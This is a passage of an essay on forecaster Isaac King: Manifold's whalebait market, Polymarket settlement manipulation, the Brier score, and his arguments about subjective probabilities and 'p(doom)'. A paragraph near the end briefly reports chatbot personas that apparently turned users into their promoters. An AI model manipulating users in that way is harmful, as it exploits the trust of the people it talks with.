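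Real-money exchanges have a related problem. Heid (2026), in *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design*, reported on a working paper about some 16,000 Polymarket contracts, each covering five minutes of bitcoin's price. The researchers, from Stanford University and Singapore Management University, estimated that manipulation around settlement had moved about $1.28 million, or about $80 a contract, from ordinary users to more sophisticated ones over two months. They blamed the contracts' design, not prediction markets in general. The same diagnosis fits Whales vs. Minnows, although traders there could see from the title that the game consisted of paying to change the outcome.

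### The rules that followed

Manifold began hiding whalebait after the episode, and a Manifold user later described large whalebait markets as "effectively dead". The site's trader leaderboard also excludes whalebait profits, so winning such a market no longer makes someone look like a good forecaster.

In its guidance for creators, Manifold lets moderators unrank a market that is about itself, resolves on something like a coin flip, or "isn't predicting anything". Whales vs. Minnows would qualify because it is about itself, and arguably also because it isn't predicting anything. Manifold also expects creators not to exploit loopholes and technicalities in their own markets, which is relevant to the worry about King's control of the closing date.

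The same guidance allowed Manifold to withhold its bonuses from self-referential markets. Otherwise, creators received Ṁ5 for each of the first 50 traders and Ṁ1 for each one after that, while the site added Ṁ20 and then Ṁ5 per trader to the pool. At those rates, a market with 1,366 traders would have brought its creator about Ṁ1,570 and its pool about Ṁ7,580. In a contest to recruit traders, Manifold would have been paying for every recruit. This stopped being an issue when the site ended those subsidies in 2024.

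The more important restriction now is that Manifold doesn't lend against unranked markets, so a whale who needs more shares can't borrow against the ones already bought. These restrictions don't ban gambling-like markets. Moderators may leave some up because people enjoy them, and a trader can still spend a whole balance on one.

### The largest loss on the site

A user once offered a bounty on Manifold for finding the account that had lost the most mana. Someone downloaded every user's profit figures and sorted them. The first name on the list, Leviathan, seemed to be there because of a bug, and the second was IsaacKing. King has joked about it on his Manifund profile.

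The ranking is a poor measure of how well he forecasts. It adds up mana, so the size of the bets matters more than how often they were wrong. Someone who lost a thousand bets of Ṁ10 in a row would be down Ṁ10,000, a tiny fraction of what King lost in one market, but would be a far worse forecaster. King also spent most of his mana in that market trying to make YES happen, rather than estimating whether it would. The loss is evidence that he misjudged a bidding war, underestimating either how cheaply the other side could grow or how long it would hold out.

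The Brier score ignores stakes, so a bad forecast on Whales vs. Minnows would barely affect it. It averages the squared gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. A forecaster who gave Whales vs. Minnows a 90% chance of YES would score 0.81 on that question, which is terrible, but over 500 questions this would add less than 0.002 to the average.

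## The case against "p(doom)" and for explicit probabilities

The Brier score can only test people who state probabilities, and many refuse to do that for an event that can happen only once, such as an AI catastrophe. Those who do are often accused of making the number up. King answered this complaint in *Understanding Subjective Probabilities* (December 2023). Three weeks later, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (January 2024), he urged people worried about AI to stop using p(doom), the best-known probability of this kind.

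### Making the number up

King argues that a 50% chance of heads describes a person's knowledge of a coin flip, though people talk as if it were a property of the coin. A coin flipped in exactly the same way lands the same way every time. The person says 50% because they don't know enough about the flip to favour either side, and more information changes that number. If a very regular machine has just flipped ten heads in a row, the next flip is more than 50% likely to be heads. Laplace's rule of succession, which King mentions in a footnote, gives the probability of heads as (heads + 1) ÷ (flips + 2). That is 11/12, or about 92%, for someone who began with no idea how the coin behaves. Someone who can see that it's an ordinary coin should stay closer to 50%, because ordinary coins are hard to rig.

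For most questions there is no such formula. Forecasters can start from a base rate (how often similar things have happened) and adjust it for whatever else they know. King admits the adjustment is a guess, and he defends guessing with a conversation about butter. Alice thinks they'll probably run out by tonight, so she's going to the shop. Bob protests that she hasn't tracked their butter use, has no tested model of how much each meal needs, and couldn't trust one anyway because they've just bought a new stove. Bob is being unreasonable, because Alice's knowledge of how cooking works and what she plans to make is enough to act on.

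Alice said "probably" and gave no figure, but King thinks such words are shorthand for ranges of numbers. The range shifts with the context. He might tell a friend driving at 140 km/h without a seatbelt that they're "likely to die", even though the chance on a long trip is below 0.1%. He also quotes *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's long-term future, on a UN climate panel report that called a catastrophic release of methane "very unlikely". In the panel's official language, that reassuring phrase can mean a chance as high as 10%. King had published a spot check of one of the book's claims in June 2023. LessWrong's *Epistemic Spot Check* describes the method as fact-checking a few of a book's claims to judge how far to trust the rest.

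King also compares estimating a probability to estimating a temperature. He can't tell whether his room is at 21, 22 or 23 degrees, but he's very sure it isn't at 15. Similarly, he doesn't know whether airport security has a 25% or a 35% chance of inspecting his suitcase, but he knows it isn't 1%. He argues that people who reject all such numbers often rely on one anyway, saying nobody can know that a risk is 20% and then acting as though it were zero.

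One commenter objected that uncertainty in people's heads doesn't rule out chance in the world. King had called the universe deterministic, though he conceded in a footnote that quantum mechanics may involve real randomness. If it does, a radioactive atom has a 50% chance of decaying within its half-life, however much anyone knows about it. The commenter also thought King had misdescribed frequentism, which King was arguing against. Frequentists define probability by how often an outcome occurs across comparable cases, so they don't need a coin to contain any "50%-ness". King's own base rates are frequencies of that kind.

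The commenter is right on both points, but King's practical advice holds, because a forecaster who doesn't know the objective chance still has to act on something. A harder question from the comments was what "50%" means if it isn't a fact about the coin. King answered that it means he can't distinguish between the two outcomes. But someone can know in detail how two outcomes differ and still give each 50%. Suppose a person rolls a die, records tails if it shows a six, and otherwise flips a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The probability of heads is 5/6 × 3/5, or 50%, and working that out requires knowing the set-up. It is better to define confidence by betting. Someone is 50% confident in an event if they would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. The same idea lets traders read a market price as a probability.

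King has a good answer to people who call such numbers meaningless, but a weaker one to people who call them unreliable. He could check his suitcase estimate by flying often, but nobody can check an estimate of human extinction that way, and he concedes that a new technology often has no useful class of past cases. He suggests building an estimate from parts that are easier to judge, then comparing the results of several methods and taking the geometric mean of their odds. If one method gives 10% and another 50%, the odds are 1:9 and 1:1, their geometric mean is 1:3, and the combined estimate is 25%. But combining the methods won't help if both rest on the same mistaken guess.

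Unreliable numbers can still be useful. A reader of the January post argued that p(doom) is at best accurate to within a factor of ten, so almost any figure is compatible with anything from 0% to 100%. Another replied that the factor should apply to the odds. A figure of 10% means odds of 1:9, so a tenfold error either way gives a range from about 1% to 53%. That range is very wide, but even a 1% chance of extinction would be alarming.

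### One term, many events

King described the January post as "Complete speculation, somewhat informed by copious arguing about the subject on Twitter." His first complaint is that "p(doom)" has no fixed meaning. It can refer to the chance that AI kills everyone within 5–10 years or within 80–200, or that everyone dies shortly after AGI or superintelligence arrives. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses it to mean doom at any time in the future, and some people include nuclear war and climate change.

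Suppose Maya and Tom agree about everything. Both think AGI has a 40% chance of arriving in the next ten years, a 40% chance of arriving later this century, and a 20% chance of not arriving this century. Both also think that, whenever it arrives, it has a 25% chance of killing everyone almost at once and a further 35% chance of taking control but leaving people alive.

| What "doom" means | Probability |
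|---|---|
| AI kills everyone within ten years | 10% |
| AI kills everyone this century | 20% |
| AI kills everyone, if AGI arrives | 25% |
| AI kills everyone or takes control this century | 48% |
| AI kills everyone or takes control, if AGI arrives | 60% |

If Maya means the first row and Tom means the last, Maya says 10% and Tom says 60%. They could argue all evening without disagreeing about what will happen.

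The confusion can also hide a real disagreement. In an example from the comments, Alice puts p(doom) at 90% and Bob puts it at 5%. Both expect AI to take power from humans, and neither is especially worried that it will kill everyone. Alice counts the loss of power as doom, while Bob counts only extinction and accepts that loss in exchange for AI. They disagree about whether the exchange is worthwhile, but their numbers make it look as if they disagree about what will happen.

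King proposes that people say exactly which event their probability is for. The Metaculus question on whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100 comes close to this. Maya and Tom would both answer about 20%, as long as they expect an AI that takes control to leave more than 5,000 people alive. Forecasters could still argue about whether AI had caused a collapse, much as traders argued about the word "superintelligence" in King's singleton market.

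Even a well-defined question like this one combines how soon AGI will arrive with how dangerous it will be, and King wants people to keep such disagreements separate. Suppose a sceptic agrees with Maya and Tom that AGI has a 25% chance of killing everyone, but thinks it has only a 4% chance of arriving in the next ten years. The sceptic then puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 1%, while Maya and Tom put it at 10%. They disagree only about when AGI will arrive, and in ten years they'll know whether it has.

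### Numbers in front of an audience

King's second complaint is that p(doom) persuades nobody. In December he had argued that numerical probabilities would cause fewer misunderstandings as more people used them, and that "Someone has to take the first step," but in January he called AI risk the worst possible place to try it. These positions are consistent, because a number can be meaningful and still be a bad way to start a conversation. Most people find both explicit probabilities and the idea that AI might kill everyone odd, and King expects people who meet the two together to reject both. He would rather they got used to numbers through remarks like "60% I'll go to the party tonight" and heard about AI in ordinary language, such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology."

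He points out that campaigners drew attention to climate change, nuclear war and asteroids without centring the debate on specific probabilities. Asteroids are an awkward example, because NASA publishes the odds that particular ones will hit Earth and few people seem to mind. But NASA calculates those odds from measured orbits, while a p(doom) usually comes from somebody's judgement, and people may object more to a probability when they can't see where it came from.

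King had tried his explainer on Magic players who knew nothing about forecasting. He reported that most were uninterested, though a few thought it a good explanation. It did better on Twitter, where he posted it whenever the subject came up. This is weak evidence for his view that a general audience won't sit through a lesson on probability before hearing about AI.

King himself had described a drawback of plain language a few weeks earlier. "It's risky" could mean 1% or 50%, and a government deciding whether to restrict AI would want to know which.

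One reader thought King had misunderstood the purpose of arguing online with e/acc supporters. Few people admit defeat in public, the reader said, so the aim is to convince onlookers, who can change their minds quietly. Someone in the thread agreed but argued that onlookers will also dismiss a person whose confidence seems unearned. The reader also expected people to answer "it's risky" by saying that all technologies are risky and we're still alive, and saw no way to rebut that without probabilities. The response was that by then the other side has brought up probability. That's fair, but it limits King's advice to how a conversation begins, and anyone who follows it still needs a probability ready.

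### The term and the tribe

King's third complaint is that "p(doom)" has become a shibboleth, a word that shows which group the speaker belongs to. People worried about AI celebrate when someone powerful uses it, and some quote a high figure to fit in. Opponents respond with the label "doomer", which lets them dismiss the whole group when one member makes a bad argument.

A reader replied that believing AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone is a far stronger marker than any term for that belief. Another commenter disagreed, saying that people respond more to familiar phrases than to ideas. For example, they hate a person who praises eugenics but will listen to one who praises embryo selection. A third commenter said they didn't identify with effective altruism because of its association with atheism, but firmly supported slowing down AGI.

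The Center for AI Safety's statement, which the AI company heads signed, supports King's case better than any of these, because it explicitly mentioned extinction and contained no number. Influential people will evidently endorse the belief when it is stated plainly. But dropping "p(doom)" wouldn't stop opponents from saying "doomer", since they can use that label just as easily against someone who never gives a figure.

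*In partial defence of p(doom)*, a later LessWrong post, argues for asking the question anyway. Its author asks people who work at leading AI companies for their p(doom) to decide what to discuss with them. If someone says 80%, the two of them can go straight to discussing what a person in that job should do. If someone says less than 1%, the author assumes they probably don't know the arguments. The author sees little use for the number between two people who already know the subject, and doesn't think the term is worth spreading.

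This is a reasonable way to start a conversation if both people mean the same event, but an engineer who says 0.5% may be thinking only of the next two years. The author's longer version, which asks how likely AGI is to cause human extinction, removes much of the ambiguity and is close to what King recommends. The assumption that a low figure shows ignorance is harder to defend. If people expect a low number to make them look uninformed, some will give a higher one, and King had already complained about people using high figures to fit in.

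### Yudkowsky's version

Yudkowsky objects to p(doom), though some people have assumed that he invented it, including the person who collected his objections in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. He wishes people would stop trading such figures, which he thinks play the social role of "some sort of weird astrological sign". Like King, he worries about tribalism and warns that people with very different views can give the same number.

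They differ more over numbers in general. Yudkowsky thinks most people lack the training to give such a figure meaningfully, and that forcing intuitions into numbers may damage their thinking. King accepts that people need practice, but his temperature comparison implies that even a rough number is worth having. One commenter sided with King, arguing that numbers make beliefs clearer and let people check whether they're consistent.

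Yudkowsky also points out that the risk depends on what people do about it, which King's list omits. Suppose two people both say 30%. One thinks there's an even chance of a worldwide halt to AI development, and that the risk is 5% with a halt and 55% without one. The other thinks the risk is 30% either way. The first has a strong reason to campaign for a halt, and the second has none.

Yudkowsky would instead ask people what minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Commenters asked whose policy he meant, and whether "prevent" meant cutting the risk to 10%, 1% or zero. Answering the second question again requires a probability, this time of a specific event under a specific policy. King's advice could cover this if he added that forecasters should also state what they assume people will do about AI.

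Other critics think people should talk less about their final figure and more about what moved it. Someone who has gone from 96% to 75% still sounds pessimistic, but their odds of doom have fallen from 24:1 to 3:1, so they must have seen strong evidence that things could go well. Averaging their figure with that of someone who has always said 5%, and who may have seen no such evidence, would hide it. Averaging could also count some evidence twice, if one person had already moved towards the other's number because they trusted the other's judgement.

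### King on AI risk and e/acc

King doesn't give his own p(doom) in either post, but he clearly takes the danger seriously. In May 2023 he asked LessWrong users for the best introductions to AI existential risk. In a footnote to his explainer, he wrote that if humanity fully understood ideal reasoning, it could build a superintelligent AI, so it's probably good that we don't.

King doesn't appear to have published a dated forecast of AGI's arrival. His closest remarks, which give neither a year nor a probability, are in undated Effective Altruism Forum comments about settling Mars. He argued that people 15 years earlier would have dismissed human-level AI, just as they would have dismissed reusable rockets. He also said his view of Mars assumed "no singularity", meaning no runaway AI progress that changes everything else first.

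He was cautious about a more immediate AI problem in autumn 2025, when a LessWrong post described chatbot personas that seemed to turn users into their promoters. King called the evidence anecdotal and showed that the estimated number of people affected depended heavily on how likely they were to post online. Most people write little or nothing online, so if the affected users were typical, the visible cases could imply upwards of a million people. If the personas were good at getting people to post, the true number might be only a few thousand.

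He was much less cautious about e/acc. In Manifund's *Write an e/acc FAQ*, he proposed summarizing the movement's ideals and the deceptive practices he accused its members of. He thought e/acc was gaining influence in Silicon Valley and would probably do harm. Austin Chen, Manifold's co-founder, offered part of the money but worried that the FAQ would be a caricature unless e/acc supporters helped with it. Chen also found some of their ideas intriguing, such as the claim that digital descendants would be morally no worse than biological ones.

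King promised to have members check it for errors, but said it would "unavoidably be rather negative", because e/acc was about "naive optimism and internet trolling" and was "not a serious intellectual movement". He added that the idea Chen liked had nothing to do with e/acc, because philosophers had discussed it since computing was invented. Chen had suggested a public dialogue instead, but King had spent weeks looking for a willing e/acc supporter without success.

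Unlike King, one critic of e/acc in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, called its members mostly earnest and serious people who think AI safety advocates are standing in the way of longer lives and prosperity. If so, an FAQ that treated them as trolls would have misled its readers. King's description also turns e/acc members into a single group that is easy to dismiss, which is what he complained "doomer" does to people worried about AI.

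King seems never to have written the FAQ. He posted no progress updates on the proposal, and his Manifund account lists no payment for it.
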